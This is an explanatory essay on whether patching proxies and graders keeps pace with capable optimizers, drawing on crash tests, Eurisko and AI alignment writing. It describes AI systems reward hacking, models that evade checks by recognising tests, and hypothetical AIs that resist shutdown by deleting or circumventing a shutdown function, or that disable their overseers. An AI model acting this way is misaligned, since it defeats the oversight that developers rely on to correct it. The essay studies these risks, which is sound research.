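# Whether repairing proxies can keep pace with increasingly capable optimizers

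## What a proxy is, and the disagreement about repairing one

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people want but cannot easily measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, police forces use reported crime as a proxy for safety, and AI developers use numerical rewards as a proxy for good behaviour. A proxy goes wrong when someone improves the number without improving what it stands for. The usual response is to repair the proxy and keep using it, but researchers disagree about whether this can keep working as AI systems grow more capable and more numerous.

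Car crash tests offer a small example. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by auto insurers, began crashing cars at 40 mph into a barrier that hit only the driver's-side quarter of the front end. A good rating was a proxy for how well a car protects the people in its front seats in that kind of crash. Manufacturers strengthened their cars and the ratings rose. IIHS then ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and its *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for a good rating on that side too. In the Toyota RAV4, the worst of the seven, the damage reached 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door opened. IIHS launched a passenger-side test in October 2017 and, according to its *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn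 good ratings* (2017), required a good or acceptable result in it for the top award of 2018.

The car makers were optimizers, which are people, organizations or AI systems that search for ways to score well on a proxy. Strengthening only the driver's side was an exploit, a way to score well on a proxy without delivering what the proxy stands for. The passenger-side test was a patch, a change to a proxy, rule or test that aims to stop a known exploit. IIHS was the metric designer, the party that writes and repairs the proxy. The patch cycle is the time from an exploit's first use until a patch takes effect. Some 2014 models already had the weaker passenger side, so this patch cycle lasted between three and five years.

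An exploit in this sense doesn't require ill intent. IIHS itself had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that meant reaching more vehicles quickly, since every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that proxies can fail even without conscious awareness, as when peahens choose peacocks by their tails.

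Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart for a 1975 article on monetary policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, because pressure to raise the number weakens its link to the goal. John and colleagues add that this pressure is always present, but proxy and goal drift apart only when nothing in the system counterbalances it. Repair could counterbalance it, so Goodhart's law alone does not settle whether repair can keep a proxy tied to its goal.

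### How a score becomes behaviour

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI system produces an output, such as an answer, a program or a robot's movement, and a grader scores it. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. The training procedure then adjusts the system's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The developers' intentions influence this process only through the grader.

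OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) shows the loop at a small scale. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers wanted a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define. The figure began by moving at random. Periodically, a person watched two short clips and picked the one closer to a backflip. The software fitted a reward function to those choices and used RL to train the figure to score well on it. It then chose the pairs of clips it was least certain about for the person to judge next. About 900 choices were enough, and they took the person less than an hour. The figure accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice, so a model of the person's judgment, rather than the person, graded most of it.

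The same method produced an exploit. A robot that was meant to pick things up learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on film. The researchers patched this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns reward through an exploit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from specification gaming, a broader term for meeting the literal terms of any objective without achieving the intended result, whether or not the weakness is in the scoring.

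Automated graders have this problem as well as human ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it through the main kinds of grader. A reward model that learns from human comparisons tends to overvalue whatever reliably pleased people during training, such as an authoritative tone. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots. Automatic checkers seem more reliable, but they check only the result and not how the system reached it. Unit tests, for example, run a piece of code and compare its output with the correct one.

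Let V(x, y) be the value the developers would place on output y for task x if they could see everything relevant, and let R(x, y) be the grader's score. Training can act only on R. Wang and colleagues call the difference V − R the proxy gap, and in their account reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs with the highest R while V declines. The gap arises because a grader compresses, giving the same score to outputs that differ in ways people care about. A flawed grader may give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated argument, and if the fabrication is easier to produce, training will favour it.

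To partly restrain the optimization, developers often maximize the average of R − βD instead of R alone. Here D measures how far the system has moved from an earlier reference version, and β sets the penalty for moving. A high β keeps the system close to familiar kinds of output, where the score is more trustworthy, but it also limits how much the system can learn.

### Christiano's prediction

Problems like the robot hand's are fairly easy to fix. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote the OpenAI post, argued two years later that such fixes would not stay easy. *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from a difference between two kinds of goal. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants gets no quick signal of success,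 and has to understand the question. Christiano argued that machine learning widens the existing advantage of the first kind of goal, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for anything with a short-term measure. He predicted that people would try to harness that power through proxies such as corporate profit or complaints against the police, and that those proxies would diverge from what people care about.

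The prediction is that for a while people will notice the problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions against manipulation. For instance, if a police force cuts complaints by discouraging people from filing them, the city might start surveying residents.

As the system grows more complex, eventually "that job itself becomes too challenging for human reasoning to solve directly". Repair then also requires trial and error, which needs a measure of success. Suppose the city has an AI system improve its police statistics and keeps whichever revisions raise public confidence in the figures. Public confidence is another proxy, now used to judge repairs to the statistics, and it has the same weakness as the complaint count, though perhaps over a longer period.

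In the last step, the combined effect of millions of optimizers, each pursuing a simple goal, hinders attempts at large-scale repair. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, tries to make this step, the most abstract part of the post, more concrete. On one reading, the optimizers raise the numbers for reported safety, health and life satisfaction so high that nobody sees a reason to intervene. On the other, the optimizers resist changes because the changes would lower their scores. How far they can resist depends on how general they are. Clarke's example of a limited system is an AI police service that minimizes complaints before the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who do not complain, but it would have no use for a long campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless. A more general system could divide its opponents' attention or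 cut funding for research into alternatives.

Clarke also lists obstacles that don't depend on AI systems resisting. A company that gives up its AI systems loses ground to competitors that keep them. People who profit from them lobby against restrictions, and eventually nobody has the skills to do the work by hand. Christiano made the last point in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other option, and those employees could stop them from reversing the change.

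Christiano's story describes what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the comments under the post, he wrote that the median outcome was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, replying there, doubted that the middle of the story could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it at once to align more AI and undo earlier damage, while people who had lost the power to undo that damage would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano conceded that the period in which people could still act might look brief to an onlooker. The post gives no timetable, so how long the first step would last, in which ordinary repair works, remains open to debate.

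### What keeping pace would mean

A recent version of the worry concerns the tests that regulators and developers apply to AI models. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) write that the standard response to a worn-out test is to replace it with a harder benchmark or a tighter protocol. They object that this leaves oversight permanently behind the systems it is supposed to check, because they think any single measure will inevitably decay under enough pressure.

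Even if they are right about single measures, repair might still keep pace, because a proxy can be worth having while people exploit it. IIHS (2025) estimates that a driver in a car with a good driver-side rating is 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a car with a poor one. Drivers benefited from those stronger structures even while some manufacturers neglected the passenger. Other exploits leave people worse off than having no proxy at all. John and colleagues retell the story of Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for rat tails. Some residents bred rats for the money, then released them into the city when the officials ended the scheme.

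Repair should therefore be judged by the harm from live exploits, meaning those in use and not yet patched. It keeps pace if that harm stays below some fixed limit as optimizers become more capable. It falls behind if the harm grows without limit, even if designers eventually patch every exploit they find. In a steady state, the number of live exploits equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time they last before being patched (the patch cycle). If optimizers find 12 exploits a year and each lasts six months, about six are live at any time. If the rate of discovery doubles, the patch cycle must fall to three months to keep the number at six. If each exploit also does twice the damage, the patch cycle must fall to about six weeks to hold total harm steady.

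Pessimists argue that every ban leaves open a nearest unblocked strategy, which is the option most similar to the banned one that is still allowed. Optimists reply that under the right conditions, patches accumulate until few exploits are worth using. Who is right depends on whether designers notice exploits and repair their cause, and on how skilled and fast the designers are.

It can be hard to notice that a proxy has failed. When the IIHS engineers removed the bumper covers from their seven SUVs, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the left and right. The Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, yet their passenger sides also gave way much more than their driver sides. The likely reason was a stronger material or a few extra millimetres of thickness on one side. Visual inspection would not catch such a difference, so someone had to crash the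 passenger side to find the weakness. The problem is worse in Christiano's later steps, because the optimizers are also pushing up the figures that people would check for a warning.

A patch can also stop an exploit without removing its underlying cause. In the crash tests, the cause was that manufacturers had the most reason to protect the seats where IIHS put a dummy. The passenger-side test extended that incentive to one more seat. In 2022 IIHS added a second-row dummy to another of its frontal tests, hoping for similar progress there. Likewise, the white lines made one trick with a robot hand easier to see, but the evaluators still judged grasps from pictures.

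A metric designer's ability to repair a proxy depends on their skill relative to the optimizer's. The designer has to predict what the optimizer will do with a new rule, or at least understand the result afterwards. Christiano makes a similar point in the second half of the 2019 post, where he discusses AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. He says efforts to suppress them work only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge or reasoning. Designers can use AI too, so improvement in optimizers' ability to find exploits does not by itself mean that designers will fall further behind in repairing them.

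How quickly a proxy can be repaired depends partly on staff and time. IIHS did not have time to test every car that might qualify for its 2018 award, so it accepted film and data from the manufacturers' own passenger-side tests and planned occasional audits. The car makers optimizing for the award were also slow, because they have to redesign and retool before they can use an exploit. Gasser and colleagues point out that an AI model in training faces no such delay, because the training process finds a response to the test and puts it into effect without anyone having to work one out.

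## The argument that every patch invites a nearby exploit

The pessimists' claim about nearest unblocked strategies comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, he describes an AI system that ranks the options it can conceive of by some criterion and takes the best one, X. The developers dislike X, so they add a penalty P that lowers the score of anything they define as X. Everything outside P keeps its old score, so when the system ranks its options again, the new winner is likely to be X′, the option most like X that escapes the penalty.

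After a patch, the new top-scoring option resembles the penalized one because similar options share most of the features that earned it a high score. Suppose a system scores heroin at 100 for producing happiness, cocaine at 98 and household help at 10. If the developers want household help, a penalty of 100 on heroin still leaves cocaine 88 points ahead of it. They would have to find and penalize every option that scores above 10.

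Yudkowsky's own example has more rounds. Programmers give an AI the goal of producing human happiness, and at first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. They add computing power, and it begins planning to give people heroin. They penalize that, and a slightly smarter version turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedule, and it plans research into a drug that isn't listed. With some work they define a category that covers forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and the AI plans a separate machine to administer the drugs. They extend the penalty to machines, and it plans to pay humans instead. They extend it to humans, taking care that the AI doesn't try to shut down psychiatric hospitals, and it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. They penalize that, and the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage.

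Then the AI becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates. The penalties on drugs don't cover this.

Exploits return after a patch because the programmers can only check their penalties against the options the AI has now, set A. If the best option in A is harmless, such as taking out the garbage, the programmers can't tell from the AI's behaviour which option would score highest in a larger set A′. Every option in A is still available in A′, so the top score cannot fall, and a single new option that scores higher than taking out the garbage would displace it. The programmers wrote the penalties to describe exploits in A, so whether the penalties also cover the new ones is partly luck.

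Yudkowsky lets the programmers see the AI's plans before it acts and rewrite its goals until the last round, and he assumes that the AI doesn't deceive them. Judged by the harm from live exploits, they keep pace perfectly for six rounds. They fail when they can no longer patch, which is a separate assumption from the recurrence of exploits. Someone could accept that exploits recur and still expect repair to keep pace for as long as AI systems remain open to correction. Yudkowsky concedes that the story might end less badly if the AI kept checking new plans with its users indefinitely, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

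### When the argument applies

Yudkowsky expects this pattern only when three conditions hold. The AI must be searching, so that when something blocks X it may find an X′ that meets the same criterion. The domain must be too rich for the designers to describe all the relevant neighbours of X. And the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe is too simple for every patch to invite a nearby exploit. If designers forbid a program to play in the centre, they can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works almost like the centre while falling outside the ban. Chess is far too large to check this way, but its rules define checkmate exactly. A chess program can therefore pursue the real goal instead of a proxy, and its programmers don't need an endless series of patches to define good play. Yudkowsky also describes a very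 early chess program that, for strange reasons, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid the right edge, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons.

The crash tests fall somewhere in between. A car has only two front corners, so IIHS could test both, but nobody can list everything that might protect a passenger in every kind of crash.

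In a comment under Yudkowsky's article, Paul Christiano wrote that people were unlikely to build an AI like the one in its story, which maximizes something minus ad hoc penalties, because the design looks doomed from the start. Yudkowsky replied that he expected the alternatives to end up maximizing something over a rich space too. Current reinforcement learning partly supports both views. Developers don't write a happiness function with a list of forbidden drugs, but when they amend a grader to stop one exploit, further training searches for whatever scores best under the amended grader. The argument can therefore apply to the training process even if the finished model doesn't maximize anything.

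### Patch resistance

Yudkowsky calls a difficulty "patch-resistant" if he expects most simple solutions to fail and the difficulty to reappear somewhere else. He does not mean it is unsolvable. In Arbital's *Patch resistance*, he gives two main reasons to expect patch resistance.

One reason a patch can invite a nearby exploit is that some means are useful for almost any goal. An AI can usually achieve more if it stays switched on. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function and the AI deletes it. When they penalize deletion, the AI writes a second function that reboots it after the shutdown. When they penalize running after a shutdown, it builds another agent to carry on its work while it is technically off. These penalties don't remove the AI's reason to stay on.

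The argument also relies on the claim that human values are complicated, even though the words for them are short. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very irregular boundary. "Make people happy, but not in some weird way" sounds like a simple instruction to a person who already shares the speaker's sense of what is weird. Yudkowsky doubts that a few labelled examples of weird behaviour could convey that sense to an AI that lacks it. He therefore predicts that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher level. He supports this prediction with thought experiments and an analogy from the history of AI, but offers no measurements.

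In the case behind this analogy, the patching eventually stopped. A ringing burglar alarm is evidence of a burglary, but an earthquake can also set it off, so someone who learns of an earthquake should think a burglary less likely. Researchers who tried to express such reasoning in formal logic had to add one special case after another. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities, yield all of these inferences from one compact model. Yudkowsky uses the episode to warn against fixing a lack of common sense with special cases. The episode also suggests that patch resistance depends partly on the tools people have, and that a problem can stop being patch-resistant when someone finds a better way to represent it.

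### Eurisko's two tournaments

In a wargame in the early 1980s, an optimizer won, faced a patch, and won again. The optimizer was Eurisko, a program that devised and tested its own rules of thumb. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote it and used it to enter Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament version of the science-fiction game Traveller in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages, and a player could field up to 100 ships and had to set about 50 parameters for each (Lenat, *EURISKO*, 1983), so nobody could check every design.

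Eurisko simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into design rules. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (George Johnson, 1984) puts the number of battles at about 10,000. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer analysis that about 20 enormous ships made the best fleet, and most entrants brought something similar. Lenat brought 96 ships. *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, lists 75 of them as slow, heavily armoured missile ships in asteroid hulls. In a typical first exchange of fire, the opponent sank about 15 of Lenat's ships and lost 5 of its own 20. After five exchanges, the opponent had no ships left and Lenat still had more than 40. He won the tournament, held in San Mateo, California, on the July 4 weekend of 1981.

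Much of the design exploited quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. The fleet also included tiny, agile ships that almost no weapon could hit. If the battle went badly, one of these could hold the line while the rest withdrew for full repairs and then returned. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

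The organizers then changed the rules. Doug Housman (1982), in a February draft titled *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*, proposed to ration missiles, give attackers at least a small chance of hitting any fighter, and abolish repairs. A reviewer's note in the draft warned that one of the new rules might let players hide huge warships between two fighters. The organizers banned repairs, which made the unhittable ships nearly useless. But Lenat's 1982 fleet, most of it very fast and completely unarmoured, also won. By his account, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new trick was for a damaged ship to sink itself so it wouldn't slow the fleet.

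The second exploit was apparently easier to find than the first, because some of Eurisko's general lessons still applied under the new rules. One was to choose values that were nearly, but not quite, extreme. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 event, and that a week would not have been enough in the first year. The February draft in his files suggests that he had more warning than his account implies, though the final rules may have differed from the draft. Either way, the organizers' patch took effect a year after the first exploit, and Lenat had a new exploit ready by the first tournament that used the patch.

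The 1982 fleet, however, had fast, unarmoured ships, whereas the 1981 fleet had slow, armoured ones. The main visible similarity was that neither fleet relied on large guns. An organizer who watched for slight variations on armoured asteroids would have missed the new design. The case therefore supports a looser version of Yudkowsky's claim, that changing the rules of a rich game tends to open a new exploit, though it may look quite unlike the old one.

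Several details also make the victory less impressive. *Note to Self* lists three such tournaments in 1981, each with a different winner and with no play-off between the winners. The runner-up in Lenat's tournament had a similar but less extreme fleet, so another player had found part of the exploit without Eurisko. No list of the 1982 fleet seems to survive, so Lenat's own description is the main evidence for it.

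The program's share of the credit is also uncertain. Lenat reviewed its results every morning, removed rules he thought were wrong, and gave himself about 60% of the credit. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, an online post, suggests that the game may have been vulnerable to anyone who simulated enough battles. For years nobody could check, because Lenat had kept the source code private. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding it in a Stanford archive in 2023, and another enthusiast has since run it. How the credit is divided matters little for the question of repair, since the rules had to withstand Lenat and his program together.

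A more serious limitation is that the contest lasted only two rounds. The tournament was new in 1981, and probably no one had optimized against its rules with such determination before. Even someone who thinks patches add up over time would expect many exploits at that stage. Lenat looked forward to a third set of rules in 1983, but he later told Johnson that he stayed away because the organizers had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again. The organizers solved their problem by excluding the optimizer, an option that an education ministry doesn't have with its schools.

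### Exploits that nobody sees

The tournament organizers could see the fleet that had beaten everyone, but John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, is more concerned with problems that stay hidden. He describes ordinary engineering as a loop of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, and fixing it. He thinks humanity probably survives if that loop works for AI, so he wants researchers to concentrate on the ways it could fail.

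In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive rewards developers for reducing error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the software from reporting errors, so it fails silently. Customers are no better off, and the executive can no longer see what needs fixing. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the simulated backflip, has the same flaw. It trains away the faults that evaluators notice and favours those they systematically overlook. This can happen even if the AI is not very capable and has no intention to deceive, because selecting for what evaluators approve of is enough to cause it. The researchers caught the robot hand's false grasp, but they would have gone on rewarding any trick they missed.

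People can also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap home fusion generator, finds that it works, and shares the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. His historical example is leaded gasoline, whose effects took decades to show. A commenter objected that its inventors knew it was harmful and sold it for profit, so hidden harm was at most part of the problem in that case. Wentworth also doesn't think AI advice would necessarily help. One adviser might tell a medieval lord who has never seen gunpowder that a rival's strange powder will explode, while another tells him it lets people see distant places. The lord has no easy and safe way to find out which is right.

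Another commenter argued that Wentworth had set up a false choice between an iterative design loop that works and one that fails. The commenter said RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it could still improve repair enough to matter. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible problems anyway, and that extra work on RLHF would make the difference only in a narrow range of cases. He put the chance that iterative design fails to align human-level AI close to 1, an intuition he said came mainly from his analogies.

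A method that hides even a small share of exploits can do more harm than good. With 12 new exploits a year and a six-month patch cycle, as before, about six are live at any time. Suppose a new training method halves the cycle for 90% of exploits but hides the other 10% for five years. The designers see the number of live exploits fall to about three, but another six are hidden, so the total rises to nearly nine. If the method hides only 2%, the total falls to about four, and the method is worth adopting. The commenter is right that a partial fix can help, but designers need some way to estimate the hidden share before they can tell whether a given fix has helped.

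*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) takes up Wentworth's challenge by examining whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and iterate carefully towards one that accepts it everywhere. If so, they would keep the ability to patch, which Yudkowsky's programmers lost in the final round. Its author nevertheless thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

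### Learning the point of a patch

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested treating patches as examples to learn from. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, he describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. When they forbid that too, it moves on to red and mauve-turquoise vases. Armstrong proposed that the robot look for what the bans have in common and learn not to break vases at all. He hoped that a robot given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people might even infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether any set of examples would be rich enough for that, and whether the robot might learn to manipulate people instead. In a later comment, he wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post.

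How well a patch works depends largely on which lesson is easiest for the AI to learn. One commenter argued that neural networks tend to find simple patterns first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule that lists vase colours. Another replied that this fails when the unwanted lesson is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be a simpler explanation of the evidence than any account of what they wanted. Patches raise the same difficulty because designers can only patch what they notice, so "don't do this where anyone can see" fits every patch as well as "don't do this" does.

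Language models have an advantage that Armstrong's robot lacked. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so a model told not to break white vases can infer that its owner would also object to breaking a blue one. Another commenter compared this to a child whose grandfather scolds him for breaking a white vase in the family shop. The child doesn't conclude that he may break the others. This weakens Yudkowsky's point that it is hard to convey what people value. He himself wrote that a single instruction would be enough if an AI's concept of "low-value" covered everything that really is of low value. Developers can also have a language model grade by applying a general principle instead of a list of banned cases.

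But a system can understand a rule's purpose and still have reason to defeat it. If a grader rewards an exploit, training makes the exploit more likely even when the model could explain why nobody wants it. A language model that grades by principle is probably a better proxy than a list, but it is still a proxy. Human optimizers show how little understanding may help. Car makers knew that passengers matter as well as drivers, and Lenat knew that the organizers had a different kind of fleet in mind, but they responded to the scoring. A clearer statement of its purpose would not have changed which designs scored best.

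## The argument that repair can converge, and the conditions it needs

Repair converges when each round leaves less to repair than the round before. It can then succeed even if every patch leaves some exploit open. Some AI researchers have practical reasons to expect convergence in AI systems, and a few mathematical results give conditions under which repeated repair works in simplified models.

### Practical reasons for optimism

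In *Putting up Bumpers*, Sam Bowman, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes a repair loop. Developers train a model and check it for misalignment, meaning aims that differ from their own. They use many methods at once, including studying its internal workings, trying to provoke it into misbehaving, and monitoring it after release. If a check turns up a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training to a point before the problem, change something and try again. Bowman hypothesizes that this loop is fairly likely to end after a reasonably small number of rounds, with no warning signs left, and that the resulting model will very probably be aligned.

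His main reason is that fooling every check would be hard. A misaligned model of roughly human ability would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal representations, and it would have to tell real opportunities from tests. When he wrote, he knew of essentially no case of accidental misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. Most problems came from understandable mistakes in training. For example, checks on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, now several generations old, found reward hacking on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed it. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because nobody would know about a case that every test had missed.

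The independence of checks matters more than their number. Suppose six checks each catch 80% of misaligned models. If their errors are unrelated, about one in 15,600 misaligned models gets past all six. But if 1% of misaligned models can recognize any check of this kind and so pass it, at least 1% will get through, however many similar checks the developers add.

Bowman is also concerned about repeating the loop of training and checking. The checks begin as audit measures, second measurements of the same goal with no reward attached. But each time developers discard a model that fails and keep one that passes, they select for passing. Suppose the checks miss one misaligned model in a hundred and never fail an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, developers need about two attempts and can be 99% confident in the one that passes. If only one attempt in a hundred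 does, they need about 50, and the model that finally passes is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. A long run of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the model that finally passes. Bowman thinks that if developers had excellent versions of all his checks, they could plausibly run the loop thousands of times without weakening the checks much. With only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many.

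Christiano, despite the story he told in 2019, also expects developers to get useful feedback before mistakes become catastrophic. In 2022 he argued that they can almost certainly study reward hacking in advance under controlled conditions and measure whether a remedy works. In one experiment he imagined, an overseer corrects an AI system whenever it tries to hack its reward, but a capable enough system could disable the overseer. Researchers could then see whether systems behave well until they are capable enough to disable it, and then do so without any earlier failed attempts. If so, researchers would have a warning and a way to test remedies. Christiano also advised choosing methods that have no particular reason to fail just when the stakes become high. For instance, if a method depends on understanding a model's internals, developers can check whether they understand the internals of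 models that are not yet dangerous.

Sceptics reply that models in real use can do things the laboratory version could not. For example, a model that keeps notes on the internet may store part of its knowledge there, where a tool that inspects only the model's internals won't find it. Christiano himself raised a more basic difficulty, which is that human evaluators may be able to train a system not to overpower them only until it exceeds human ability. Experiments on weaker systems would then give a false sense of security. He also expected that even a convincing demonstration might lead to a delay of only a year or two.

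Grue_Slinky, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether the first part of *What failure looks like* was likely enough to worry about. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* begins with George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve linear optimization problems, in the late 1940s. Dantzig used it to plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar, and the next plan had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and followed a common-sense diet. Grue_Slinky concluded that people try a new tool on everything, learn where it fails and stop using it there, and that this exploration rarely causes large-scale harm.

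However, the patches in this story did not converge. The bouillon cubes were a new exploit that the ban on vinegar didn't cover, and Dantzig was safe because he could recognize an absurd diet and decline to eat it. A commenter similarly argued that early algorithms only gave advice, so people could explore their limits at almost no risk, whereas a reinforcement learning system has to act on its environment to be useful. Another commenter thought the precedent was weak because Christiano's story applies only when AI runs a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%.

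At the end of the 2010s, Grue_Slinky also saw no particular evidence that the predicted decline had begun. Developers have since found and partly fixed reward hacking in models such as Claude 3.7, which fits Grue_Slinky's view and the early stage of Christiano's story equally well.

### Refitting a rule to people who react to it

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies rules that change the behaviour they are based on. For example, when a bank charges a risky borrower a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely. The usual response to such shifts is to keep refitting the rule to new data.

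An example with a single number shows when repair converges. Suppose a lender wants its standard for a good application to match the average score that applicants report. With a standard of zero, the average is 10. Each point added to the standard leads applicants to inflate the average by e points. Each year the lender resets the standard to the latest average, so the next standard is e times the current one, plus 10.

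If e is 0.5, the standard goes from 0 to 10, 15 and 17.5, and settles at 20, with each refit halving the remaining distance. If e is 1.2, it goes from 0 to 10, 22 and 36.4, and keeps growing. The only standard that a refit would then leave unchanged is −50, and each refit moves the lender further from it. The lender follows the same procedure in both cases, so whether the standard settles depends on how strongly applicants react, with the dividing line at e = 1.

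Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version for rules with many parameters. It rests on three assumptions:

- A change to the rule shifts the data by at most ε times the size of the change. This number ε is the sensitivity, and it corresponds to e in the lender's case.
- The loss, which is the penalty for errors, has one clear minimum and curves upward from it at a rate of at least γ.
- The slope of the loss changes gradually, at a rate of at most β, as the rule or the data change.

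Each refit then multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ, so refitting converges whenever ε is less than γ/β. For the lender, who minimizes squared error, γ and β are equal and the threshold is 1. If any of the three assumptions fails, refitting may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey of the field, also warns that convergence is not guaranteed without all three.

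If the reaction is abrupt, convergence is no longer guaranteed. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the rule is a number between 0 and 1 that should match an outcome, but the outcome is 1 when the rule is below one half and 0 otherwise. Refitting then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Clever optimizers may well react abruptly. After one round of rule changes, Lenat switched from slow, armoured ships to fast ones with no armour.

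Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using credit records of 18,357 people. Applicants could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, and these changes were easier to make when ε was higher. Refitting settled within a few rounds at low values of ε and failed to settle at high ones. A gentler procedure, which adjusted the rule by one small step each round, also settled at low values, even though none of those values met the theorem's condition for it. This kind of refitting therefore sometimes works where the theorem offers no guarantee.

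Designers can also make refitting converge for a broader class of problems by fitting each new rule to data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, as *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves. This helps, for example, when people overcorrect. Suppose that refitting to only the latest data makes each rule 10 minus 1.2 times the previous one. Starting from 0, the rule swings more and more widely, to 10, −2 and then 12.4. If the designer averages the data from the last two rounds, the swings shrink and the rule settles at about 4.5.

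A rule that has stopped changing may still fail to serve its purpose. When the lender's standard settles at 20, half of the average reported score is inflation, and nobody has become more likely to repay. The standard matches the data exactly, so refitting leaves it unchanged.

A stable rule may not even be the best one by the designer's own measure, because refitting treats the latest data as fixed and ignores how the next rule will change them. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin that becomes more biased, and so easier to predict, as the forecast gets stronger. If the coin's initial bias and the effect of the forecast are both 0.2, refitting settles on a forecast strength of 0.25, but a strength of 0.33 would give the smallest error. They prove that this gap is small when people react weakly. But the proof concerns the loss the designer chose, which may differ from what the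 designer cares about. In the credit simulation, the loss depended on who had actually defaulted, which is close to what a bank cares about. A police force that refits its targets to reported crime has no comparable outcome to check them against.

### Changing the proxy before it does harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a case in which a person can change a robot's proxy. Resources are limited, and the person cares about more attributes of the world than the proxy can include. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

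Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately, because before the first check it might ruin something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, so it takes resources from omitted attributes only when it spends them on included ones. The person should then build the proxy from the attributes that currently matter most, meaning those where extra resources would add the most value. Close to the current state, any increase in this proxy also makes the person better off.

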